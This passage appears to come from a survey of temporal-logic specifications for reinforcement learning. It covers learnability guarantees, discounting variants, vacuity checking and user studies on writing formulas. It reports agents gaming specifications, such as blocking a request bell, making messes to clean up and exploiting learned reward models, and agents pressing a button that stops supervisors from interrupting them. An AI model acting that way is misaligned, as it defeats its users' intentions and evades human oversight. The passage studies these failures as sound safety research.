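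However, the deadline becomes part of the task. Suppose *e* is 0.05 in the choice between the gamble and the wait. With a deadline of 10 steps, waiting succeeds in 37 per cent of runs, so the agent should gamble. With 20 steps, waiting succeeds in 62 per cent, so the agent should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice at 15 steps. The best choice still depends on a number, but a deadline is easier to choose than a discount factor because people know roughly how long they are willing to wait for coffee. The agent also needs to know how much time it has left, since a detour that makes sense early in a run may be too long near the end.

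Deadlines suit tasks that finish better than tasks that continue forever. Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that on finite runs, "always eventually *p*" and "eventually always *p*" both mean that *p* is true at the last step. A patrol that should keep returning to the office could therefore satisfy the formula by being there only at the end. Time limits are also awkward to write in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues note that "*a* holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts, so they see an advantage in languages such as SPECTRL, which express finitary tasks more briefly.

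### Knowing something about the environment

PAC algorithms also exist for endless runs if the designer can rule out the hardest environments. The simplest assumption is a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If the designer knows that any door that can open has at least a 1 per cent chance of opening on each push, then 161 pushes are enough to choose the right door with 90 per cent confidence. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other knowledge that works, including which transitions are possible, how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, and limits on how long runs last. The last two come from work published in 2024.

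A designer may have such knowledge for a simulator or a simple machine. It is harder to justify for a robot that works among people, because someone would have to set a lower limit on the probability of events that nobody has yet seen.

Some guarantees have the same requirement, but it arises in the choice of discount factor. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive rewards and discount factors from the formula so that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. In 2021, Alur and colleagues pointed out that this holds only for discount factors close enough to 1, and that how close depends on the transition probabilities. For the gamble and the wait, the discount factor away from the goal must exceed 1 / (1 + *e*). This threshold is 0.952 if *e*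 is 0.05 and 0.999 if *e* is 0.001, so nobody can choose a safe value without knowing something about *e*.

Another option is to weaken the guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm that trains for a fixed time and then reports a policy and a limit on how far that policy could be from the best one. The user at least learns how much the training has established, though the limit can be 1, which rules out nothing.

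### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting mode, and they apply the discount factor γ only at those visits rather than at every step. A run that keeps returning to accepting modes forever therefore earns 1 / (1 − γ), however long it takes between visits.

With γ = 0.9, waiting now returns 10 and gambling returns 5, for any *e* above 0. For "always eventually office", the steady route returns 10 and the risky route returns 10α, so the agent takes the steady route.

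According to the paper's introduction, the best policy under eventual discounting is proven to maximise the satisfaction probability. The theorem guarantees only that this policy's satisfaction probability is within 2 log(1/γ) × *O* of the highest possible, where *O* is the maximum, over policies, of the average number of accepting visits in runs that fail.

The difference matters when a run can collect many visits before it fails. Suppose the agent must keep returning to the office and never break a plant. One policy visits the office 100 times and then always breaks a plant, so it never satisfies the formula. A second policy patrols safely forever in 60 per cent of runs and breaks a plant before its first visit in the rest. With γ = 0.99, the first policy returns 63.4 and the second returns 60, so the agent chooses the first, which always fails. With γ = 0.999, the first returns 95 and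 the second returns 600, so the agent correctly chooses the second. As with Bozkurt and colleagues' method, a high enough discount factor works, but how high depends on the environment.

Eventual discounting doesn't help with the stiff doors. For "eventually office", the return is the satisfaction probability divided by 1 − γ, so it is just as hard to learn.

### Discounted LTL

The other approach is to change what the formula means, so that delay counts in the specification itself. Discounted LTL keeps the syntax of LTL but gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ below 1:

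- "eventually *p*" scores λ<sup>n</sup> if *p* first becomes true at step *n*, and 0 if it never does;
- "always *p*" scores 1 − λ<sup>n</sup> if *p* first fails at step *n*, and 1 if it never does;
- "φ and ψ" takes the lower of the two scores.

Alur and colleagues (2023) show that discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm. Events in the distant future barely affect the score, so a small error in a transition probability barely affects the choice of policy. A reward machine can reproduce the scores exactly if all the operators share one discount factor, but the best policy may need unlimited memory if the factors differ.

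Under discounted LTL, a run that violates the original formula can score higher than one that satisfies it. For "(eventually delivered) and (always not plant)" with λ = 0.99, a run that delivers the coffee at step 20 and breaks a plant at step 100 scores 0.82 for the delivery and 0.63 for the plants. Its overall score is the lower of the two, 0.63. A run that delivers at step 60 and never breaks a plant scores 0.55 for the delivery and 1 for the plants, so 0.55 overall, although it is the only one of the two that plain LTL accepts. Someone who wants plants to be safe forever would have to choose λ carefully, as they would a penalty in reward code.

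### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017 for the same reason. In this logic, each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually goal" means the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always good" means the agent stays in good states until the operator expires.

Let *m* be the probability that the operator survives a step. If an action keeps the agent in a good state with probability *q* per step, the score *V* of "always good", starting in a good state, satisfies *V* = (1 − *m*) + *mqV*. Either the operator expires now, which counts as success, or it survives and the agent must stay in a good state for another step. Solving for *V* gives:

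***V* = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *mq*)**

With *m* = 0.9, a perfectly safe action scores 1, an action that fails once in 1,000 steps scores 0.991, and one that fails once in 100 steps scores 0.917. Plain LTL would give 1, 0 and 0. (The formula printed in the paper gives a perfectly safe action a score of only 0.09, which must be a mistake. The one above follows from the paper's own construction.)

The price is that the survival probability now influences which policy is best. Suppose one route reaches the goal for certain in 10 steps, and another takes a single step but succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The sure route scores *m*<sup>10</sup> and the short one 0.8*m*:

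| Survival probability *m* | Sure route, 10 steps | Short route, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | **0.72** |
| 0.99 | **0.90** | 0.79 |

The preference flips at about *m* = 0.976. If the sure route were 30 steps long, the short route would be preferred even at *m* = 0.99. Littman and colleagues introduced the language as independent of the environment, but the designer has to fit *m* to the distances in the building for a choice like this. In the 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues also object that the meaning of geometric LTL is unclear when one operator is nested inside another, as in the coffee formula.

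The table compares the replies on the gamble and the wait, with *e* = 0.05 and γ, λ and *m* all set to 0.9. The last column shows whether a PAC algorithm can exist for "eventually goal" under each objective, with no assumptions about the transition probabilities.

| Objective | Gamble | Wait | PAC algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0.5 | **1** | no |
| Eventual discounting | 5 | **10** | no |
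| Discounted reward | **4.5** | 2.8 | yes |
| Deadline of 10 steps | **0.5** | 0.37 | yes |
| Discounted LTL | **0.45** | 0.28 | yes |
| Geometric LTL | **0.45** | 0.28 | yes |

The objectives with a guarantee all favour the gamble here. Larger parameters or a longer deadline would change that for *e* = 0.05, but not for every *e*. An agent can learn these objectives in a predictable time because they give little weight to what happens late in a run, which is when waiting often succeeds.

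### How much the impossibility results matter

The theorems concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm can work in every environment within a fixed number of steps, and the environments where an algorithm fails contain decisive events that are extremely rare. If the office doors open once in ten pushes, an ordinary algorithm will learn the task quickly, even though nobody can promise this in advance. In 2021, Alur and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggested that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

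Many of the training experiments described earlier also used runs of limited length, where the theorems don't apply. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider finite horizons sufficient for many practical tasks. For an errand like fetching coffee, a generous deadline barely changes what the user wants and restores the guarantee in principle. The guarantee may still be of little use in practice, because *N* depends on the number of states, and a robot arm with continuous positions has infinitely many.

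The results matter most for prohibitions that have to hold over a long working life. Suppose a route past the plants breaks one plant per 100,000 moves on average. An agent that trains on it for 10,000 moves has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no breakage, in which case the route looks safe. Over a million moves in service, the robot would almost certainly break at least one plant, and ten on average.

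Switching back to reward code would not solve this. With γ = 0.99 and the penalty of 6 from the repaired coffee code, breakages at that rate lower the expected return by about 0.006, far less than the 0.1 penalty for a single move. A PAC algorithm could guarantee a nearly optimal return and still choose the route that breaks the plants. To find out whether the route is safe enough, someone would have to test it for much longer or know from another source how often such accidents happen.

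## Can an agent satisfy the formula and defeat its purpose?

An agent can satisfy a formula in a way the formula's author would reject. The standard used so far, which counts a policy as good if it is likely to satisfy its formula, misses this problem. Behaviour that fulfils the stated objective but defeats its purpose is called specification gaming. Hand-written rewards are notorious for it, and some researchers present temporal logic as a remedy.

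In their 2016 paper on truncated LTL, Li and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes in an office and learns to make messes so it can clean them up. They blame such failures on rewards that don't capture the meaning of the task, so they compute the reward from a formula instead. A robustness score above zero guarantees that a run satisfies the formula, as they state in both the 2016 paper and a 2017 one.

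That guarantee helps when a reward misrepresents the written task, but if the written task misstates what its author wants, a faithful translation preserves the mistake.

### When the reward misrepresents the task

The compiled coffee automaton gives reward only for entering the Delivered state, so there is no pickup bonus for the agent to exploit by stepping on and off the coffee machine. This is a benefit of generating the reward from a formula.

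Translating by hand can also introduce errors. In the score that Li and colleagues print for their toaster task, the part for "touch neither the table nor the toaster" takes the larger of two margins, but their rules require the smaller. A gripper 2 cm inside the toaster and 30 cm clear of the table would score 0.3 on this part instead of −0.02. This is probably a misprint, since they generated the reward automatically, but a correct compiler would prevent such a mistake.

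Even if the robustness score is correct, a positive score guarantees only that a single run satisfies the formula, while training maximises the average over runs. For example, one policy might score 0.1 in every run, while another scores 0.5 in 80 per cent of runs and −0.1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.38, but violates the formula in a fifth of its runs.

### When the formula misrepresents the intention

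Translating the office-cleaning robot's reward directly into a formula gives "eventually *picked up trash*". If the office is already clean, the robot can satisfy this formula only by making a mess. "Eventually always *clean*" is better, because a robot in a clean office can satisfy it by doing nothing. Reward code that scores the state of the floor at the end of the run would make the same improvement.

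Li and colleagues also had to close loopholes in their own formulas. The robot arm was meant to visit red, green and blue goals in order, but "red, then green, then blue" would allow it to visit blue first, as long as it came back to blue at the end. They had to think of and add each clause that forbids visiting a goal too early or returning to it later.

Their toaster formula mentions the table, the toaster, the slot and the gripper, but not the bread, whose position they didn't track. An empty gripper could satisfy the formula by moving to the slot and opening. The robot did place the bread in all ten test trials, so the omission was harmless there.

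### Preventing requests and standing still

Suppose people in the office ring a bell when they want coffee, and the robot's specification is:

**always (if *request*, then eventually *served*)**

"If *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. If the robot parks in front of the bell so that nobody can ring it, *request* is never true, so the run satisfies the formula.

An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability may even prefer to block the bell. If three requests arrive in each run and the robot has a 95 per cent chance of serving each, trying to serve them satisfies the formula in about 86 per cent of runs (0.95³), while blocking the bell satisfies it in every run.

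If we add "and eventually *request*" to the formula, a robot that blocks the bell no longer satisfies it. But the robot also fails on a day when nobody wants coffee, unless it rings the bell itself. A clause requiring the bell to stay accessible would stop the robot from parking at the bell, but it might shut the office door instead.

Reward code can have the same loophole or the opposite one. A robot that loses a point for each unserved request can avoid the penalty by blocking the bell, while one that earns a point for each cup served can earn more by ringing the bell itself.

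A formula that only prohibits things is even easier to satisfy, because it doesn't require the robot to do anything. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies "always not *plant*". The coffee formula also requires a delivery, so standing still satisfies it with probability 0.

### Vacuity checking

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long known about the problem with requests. They use model checkers, programs that determine whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying the security of computer chips, notes that a system satisfies "every request is eventually followed by a grant" if it never sends requests, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

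*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives an early definition by Beer and colleagues, in which a formula holds vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with any other formula without changing whether the system passes. If the part occurs only once, a checker can test this without trying every replacement. It substitutes *true* or *false*, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the system again. This takes at most about one extra check for each part of the formula.

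Applying this test to individual behaviours shows what it catches and what it misses:

| Formula | Behaviour | Stricter formula | Still satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (if *request*, then eventually *served*) | block the bell | always not *request* | yes, so vacuous |
| always (if *broken*, then eventually *swept up*) | break nothing | always not *broken* | yes, so vacuous |
| always not *plant* | stand still | always *false* | no |
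| eventually *picked up trash* | make a mess, then clean it up | eventually *false* | no |

The check detects the blocked bell but also flags the careful robot that never breaks anything, so a person has to decide whether the vacuity matters. It misses the robot that stands still and the one that makes a mess, because their formulas have no unused part. It would also miss a robot that serves one request and then blocks the bell, because that one request is enough to make *served* affect whether the formula holds.

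The check is still an advantage of writing tasks as formulas. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about the software that runs AI agents, reports that vacuity checking is now standard in commercial model checkers but has no equivalent for the commands and test suites that decide whether an agent's work is complete. Hand-written reward code also lacks an equivalent, because it has no separate clauses for a checker to replace.

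### Vacuity in learned policies

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) adapts the check to reinforcement learning. A policy's vacuity score for part of a formula is the share of its successful runs that would still satisfy the formula after the stricter replacement. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and 20 of those successes depend on the part, the score is 60/80, or 0.75.

One experiment used FrozenLake, a standard grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a clause requiring an agent that steps on an activation square to visit a reset square later. One eight-move route steps on the activation square and then visits the reset square, while another route, also eight moves long, avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

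Of 50 agents trained on a reward for satisfying the formula, 44 had a higher vacuity score than comparable policies, and the average difference across all 50 was 0.24. Adding potential-based shaping reversed the pattern, with scores 0.17 lower on average. The shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the training method affected which of several equally good policies the agent learned.

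In a version of the taxi task, the taxi had to visit a certain place if it received a maintenance warning. Every learned policy avoided the warning, so the results don't show whether the taxi would have made the visit. Policies trained on the ordinary task reward also avoided the warning, so the formula did not cause the avoidance.

Neither result is a clear case of gaming, because it can be sensible to avoid triggering a duty. Bacchiani advises preferring policies that exercise the clause, or retraining towards them. For "if *broken*, then eventually *swept up*", that would favour a robot that breaks things. Bacchiani also recommends testing the policy in situations that force the trigger, which doesn't have this drawback. The environments were small, and Bacchiani wrote the extra clauses for the study, so the results don't show how often vacuity occurs in practice.

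Weakening a clause and retraining may not show whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that always satisfies the original formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. If the two training runs produce different policies, the agent may have settled on a different optimal one.

Bacchiani's audit also includes a case where the formula clearly helped. In a test called Safe Interruptibility, an agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. With the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button, compared with none of 100 with rewards based on "eventually *goal* and always not *button*". The formula worked because its author had foreseen the problem and banned the button. A large enough penalty for pressing it in reward code might also have worked.

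A ban in the formula doesn't ensure that the agent learns to obey it. In another test, a formula required agents to avoid a punishable act when their supervisor was absent. All 50 agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula did so just half the time, the same as agents trained on the task reward. With shaping, all 50 learned to satisfy it every time.

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

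Some of the clearest examples of gaming a formula come from reactive synthesis, where software computes a controller directly from a specification instead of training one. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the system behaves as required", so a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze of two rows of three cells. Robots can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes the other robot will keep visiting the remaining two corners, so it can't block the passage forever.

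The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to move up, then occupies the lower left corner and stays there. This makes the assumption that the other robot will visit that corner false, so the controller satisfies its specification without doing its job. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controller blocks the middle passage instead. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) describes a similar robot that stands beside a door forever so that the door can never open.

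A vacuity check would detect the problem with the maze controller, because the assumption never holds in its runs. Majumdar and colleagues instead prevent the problem during synthesis. Their algorithm requires that, at every point, the other robot still has some way to keep fulfilling its assumption. For the maze, this produces a controller that waits its turn and visits both corners. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual algorithm's.

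No LTL formula can express this requirement, because an LTL formula is evaluated on each run separately. If the other robot stays in its corner, the record of the run doesn't show whether the controlled robot would have let it pass. Logics that describe branching futures can express the requirement, but most methods for training agents from formulas use LTL or similar logics.

The algorithm also protects only what the designer has written down as an assumption. It would keep the passage open for the other robot but would not protect a plant that the specification doesn't mention. A more direct solution is to ensure that the environment can fulfill the assumption whatever the system does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that the system then can't prevent the environment from fulfilling it. In the office, the solution could be to let people order coffee by phone.

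### How often do learned agents exploit formulas?

Few documented cases of trained agents exploiting a formula, a reward machine or its labels have turned up. In the cart experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the agents that stayed on the left were stuck on a poor policy, not exploiting a loophole.

The agents that reversed through red lights in the noisy-label experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues are also a doubtful case, because their training rewards did penalise running the light. In another experiment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour. The labels were least reliable at the edge of the pillar's range, and the researchers suggest that agents coped by driving closer, which would avoid the errors rather than exploit them.

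The shortage of cases of gaming is weak evidence that formulas prevent it. Most experiments measure how often a policy satisfies its formula, and a policy that games the formula counts as a success. To detect gaming, researchers need a separate measure of what they wanted, such as whether the bread ended up in the toaster.

### Learning the reward from people

A different specification language may not help if the problem is that people can't write down everything they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that users often understand a task only implicitly and that some intentions may be impossible to state simply and precisely. It proposes reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict the person's judgement, and the agent trains on the model's predictions.

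The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. A person who watched the coffee robot park in front of the bell would object at once, even if they had never thought to forbid it.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that agents can also game learned rewards, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They reproduced results from three Atari games in which new agents trained on a reward model that no longer received feedback. The model's estimate of the agents' performance rose while their game scores collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore recommended continuing to collect feedback during training, so that people can correct the model when an agent finds a loophole.

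Agents still exploit much newer reward models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With a reward based on the simulator's record of task completion, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

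The usual checks would not have caught this. Success went up, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. Robometer scored a success above a failure that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each run by exp(score/β), where β controls how far the policy can move, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if β = 1 and a robot starts with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures, and the first two outcomes score 0.8 while the other failures score 0.2, training changes the shares to about 25, 20 and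 55 per cent. Successes and wrong drawers both become more common because they score higher than the other failures.

Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to predict correctly which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. In that arrangement, the share of runs with this error rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while the other two showed no such increase. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent after training on task completion.

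These reward models were frozen, so the experiments don't test Leike and colleagues' recommendation to keep collecting feedback. The comparison does favour using an exact condition where one is available. But the completion reward also had a gap, because it didn't forbid opening the upper drawer. Across all runs, including successful ones, the share in which the robot opened that drawer rose by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.6 to 9.6.

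A formula could close that gap with "eventually *middle drawer open* and always not *upper drawer opened*". The simulator can measure both facts exactly, but a robot that relies on a camera needs a learned detector for each. If the detectors confuse the drawers as Robometer did, an agent trained on their labels can earn the reward for opening the wrong one. A vacuity check won't reveal the mistake because it doesn't test whether the labels are correct.

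## Do people write and read specifications more accurately than rewards?

A compiler can turn a formula into a reward without mistakes, but it can't correct a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. The case for temporal specifications therefore depends partly on whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas than with reward code. Of the five studies below, two compare simple goals with rewards or with other kinds of program, and three test how well people write or read temporal formulas. None directly compares temporal formulas with reward code.

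### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

In *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025), Rani, Booth and Sreedharan showed 15 people, ten of whom had never taken an AI course, videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to recharge. For each video, the participants specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

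Two smaller variants changed the videos or the form of the reward. A separate group saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos matched it.

| Test | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that marked facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with scores for facts only and one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |
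| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are equally capable with goals and rewards. That fits the last three rows, but in the main study people got rewards right more than twice as often as goals.

The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that is true only partway through the task. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, so it could never achieve the whole list. The temporal formula "eventually (*holding* and eventually *delivered*)" can express what they probably meant. The mistake suggests that people naturally describe a task as a series of events, which is mildly encouraging for temporal logic. But the study only let participants specify end states, so it doesn't show that they could have written the formula.

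The scoring also favoured rewards, because a reward that allowed several best behaviours could still count as correct, while a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those ambiguous rewards, accuracy for rewards falls from 47 to 38 per cent, still about twice the accuracy for goals.

More importantly, the tasks left out much of what makes rewards difficult. Actions were deterministic, and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so nobody could have written a reward like the pickup bonus for coffee, which the agent collects forever by stepping on and off the machine. Such loops were possible in Booth and colleagues' experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, where even people experienced in reinforcement learning often submitted faulty rewards.

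Participants preferred goals. In the main study, 87 per cent found goals easier to specify. Participants took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and rated the mental demand at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 20. But they got far fewer goals than rewards right, so a specification that feels easy to write may still be wrong.

### Programming a household robot

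*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study at the University of Chicago, in which 409 people programmed a simulated robot by dragging blocks on a screen. Each person completed three of ten household tasks, such as bringing coffee from the kitchen to somebody in an unknown room.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four methods. Some wrote a sequence of actions, and others wrote if-then rules. A third group stated only the robot's goals, and software worked out the actions. The last group specified most of a Markov decision process by choosing the goals, the relevant features of the environment and the actions the robot could try. The table gives the averages, with usability on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100:

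| Method | Correct programs | Blocks | Minutes | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions | 72% | 6.2 | 4.8 | 68 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 | 4.3 | 69 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 | 5.3 | 62 |
| Full decision process | 51% | 8.7 | 5.3 | 54 |

People who wrote sequences were correct significantly more often than people who wrote goals, but the difference between goals and rules was not significant. Ayalew and colleagues nevertheless describe performance with goals as similar to performance with both sequences and rules.

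Goals were less than half as long as any other kind of program, yet people didn't write them faster or more accurately, so a shorter description isn't necessarily easier to get right. People did do better with goals when the robot had to consider many possibilities, such as a toy that could start in any room, than with if-then rules, which had to cover each case.

As in the study by Rani and colleagues, some people described the steps instead of the result. Among those who submitted a wrong goals-only program, 34 per cent had made each step a goal. Another 20 per cent stated a goal that didn't match what the robot could perceive. The robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory, so a goal that the kitchen be empty presumably also had to require the robot to be in the kitchen.

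The study provides little evidence about numerical rewards. The researchers worried that people would struggle to choose numbers, so participants gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, which the software converted to a reward of 5, 3 or 1. Even with these three levels, some participants failed to put their goals in a clear order in a task where the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in.

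### Three misunderstandings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied temporal formulas directly. The project began after two of them attended a talk on using LTL to plan robot movements. The introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students, then used the most revealing questions to test 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and a last group of 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were short and mostly concerned a panel of coloured lights. The table shows how often people made mistakes when translating in each direction:

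| Group | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing was much harder than reading. Some of the errors came from ambiguous English rather than the logic. For instance, "Blue will turn on" was meant to allow a light that was already on, but some students reasonably required it to be off first. Such answers made up 18 of the 285 formulas from the group of 57, or about 6 of the 47 percentage points.

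Three of the misunderstandings are easy to reproduce in the office. In each run below, the last label repeats forever.

| Intention | Formula | Run | Formula satisfied? | Intention met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve every request | if *request*, then eventually *served* | {}, {request}, {} | yes | no |
| Touch no plant before reaching the office, if the agent ever goes there | (not *plant*) until *office* | {} | no | yes |
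| Serve exactly one cup | eventually (*served* and next always not *served*) | {served}, {}, {served}, {} | yes | no |

The first formula needs "always" in front. Without it, the formula applies only to step 0, when nobody has made a request, so the robot can ignore the request on step 1. Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas, and each group made it at least once on every writing question.

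The second formula requires the agent to reach the office eventually, because "φ until ψ" is false if ψ never becomes true. Many people think "φ until ψ" only requires φ to hold while ψ is false. About half of the group of 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas into English, and so did two of the researchers. The intended rule is "(always not *plant*) or ((not *plant*) until *office*)".

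The third formula is true if some serving has no other serving after it. The last of several servings meets that condition, so the robot can deliver any number of cups as long as it eventually stops. People who write this formula seem to assume that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Four of the researchers' answers relied on this assumption, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. A correct version is "(not *served*) until (*served* and next always not *served*)", which rules out any earlier cup.

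A compiler would accept all three formulas, and an agent trained on the first could earn full reward while ignoring nearly every request. Vacuity checking might reveal the first mistake, but it wouldn't catch the third, because every part of that formula affects the result.

The participants had no software to show them which runs their formulas allowed, so people with better tools might make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the formulas were shorter than most real specifications. All the students came from one university course.

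We can't tell which kind of specification is harder to write by comparing the 47 per cent of formulas that students got wrong with the 53 per cent of participants who submitted a faulty reward in the study by Booth and colleagues. In that study, a reward counted as faulty if it failed in any layout, and participants had an hour and could train agents to test their rewards.

### Judging what a formula permits

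Even if an expert writes the formula, other people may need to check it before they rely on the robot. Many papers claim that temporal logic makes this easier. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal specifications as interpretable or transparent. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

They then tested it on 62 adults, using signal temporal logic. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team. For each of 30 starting positions and formulas, participants chose one of three answers:

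- every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game;
- some plan that satisfies the formula loses;
- no plan can satisfy the formula.

On average, participants chose correctly 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. Half of the formulas were valid, so a person who approved every formula without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent.

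Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because the checker has to find the plan that satisfies the formula but still does the wrong thing.

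Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

In a follow-up that is also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The new game asked whether a formula guaranteed that an agent would reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. There were only two possible answers, valid or invalid, and three groups:

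| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

People in the two example groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied a formula to call it valid, or one losing run that satisfied it to call it invalid. In the group with feedback, software rejected any run that broke the formula. The other group got no feedback, and 34 per cent of the runs its members drew broke the formula.

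The overall accuracy of 65 per cent isn't clearly better than the 45 per cent in the earlier study, because random guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent in the earlier study. Participants scored 15 points above chance, compared with 12 points in the earlier study.

Drawing examples roughly doubled the time but made no significant difference to accuracy. The groups were small, though, with 15 people in the group with feedback and 13 in the group without examples after the researchers excluded those who had given up. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy between these groups runs from −6 to 16 points, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement.

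The procedure also made it too easy to confirm a wrong answer. Three winning runs don't show that a formula is safe, because a fourth run might lose. Without feedback, people who wrongly approved a faulty formula were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected one. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then checking whether the formula would stop it.

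Both studies' results count against the claim that formulas are easy to interpret, but they don't show that rewards are easier, because neither study asked anyone to judge a reward function. People could be just as bad at checking reward code for loopholes, which also means considering every behaviour that might earn a high return.

### Patterns, structured English, examples and training

Advocates of temporal logic can reply that ordinary users shouldn't have to write raw formulas. Users could instead fill in the blanks in a tested formula, called a specification pattern. Greenman and colleagues mention a catalogue of these patterns by Dwyer and colleagues, based on industrial and academic examples, and another by Menghi and colleagues, based on hundreds of robot missions described in ordinary language.

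A pattern for "exactly once", for example, could contain the formula "(not *p*) until (*p* and next always not *p*)". The user would only have to replace *p* with *served* and would not risk misusing "eventually". A pattern for answering requests would already include the "always" that many people leave out.

The user still has to choose the right pattern, and even the right pattern can have a loophole. For example, the office bell formula, "always (if *request*, then eventually *served*)", is a standard request-response pattern, but the robot could satisfy it by blocking the bell. Programmers can also build a library of tested functions for reward code, so patterns aren't unique to logic. None of the five studies measured whether patterns reduce mistakes.

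Another option is to replace the symbols with structured English. Siu and colleagues showed some formulas as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither format made a significant difference to accuracy. This suggests the difficulty lay less in the symbols than in working out what the formula allows. The experiment tested only reading, so structured English might still help people write.

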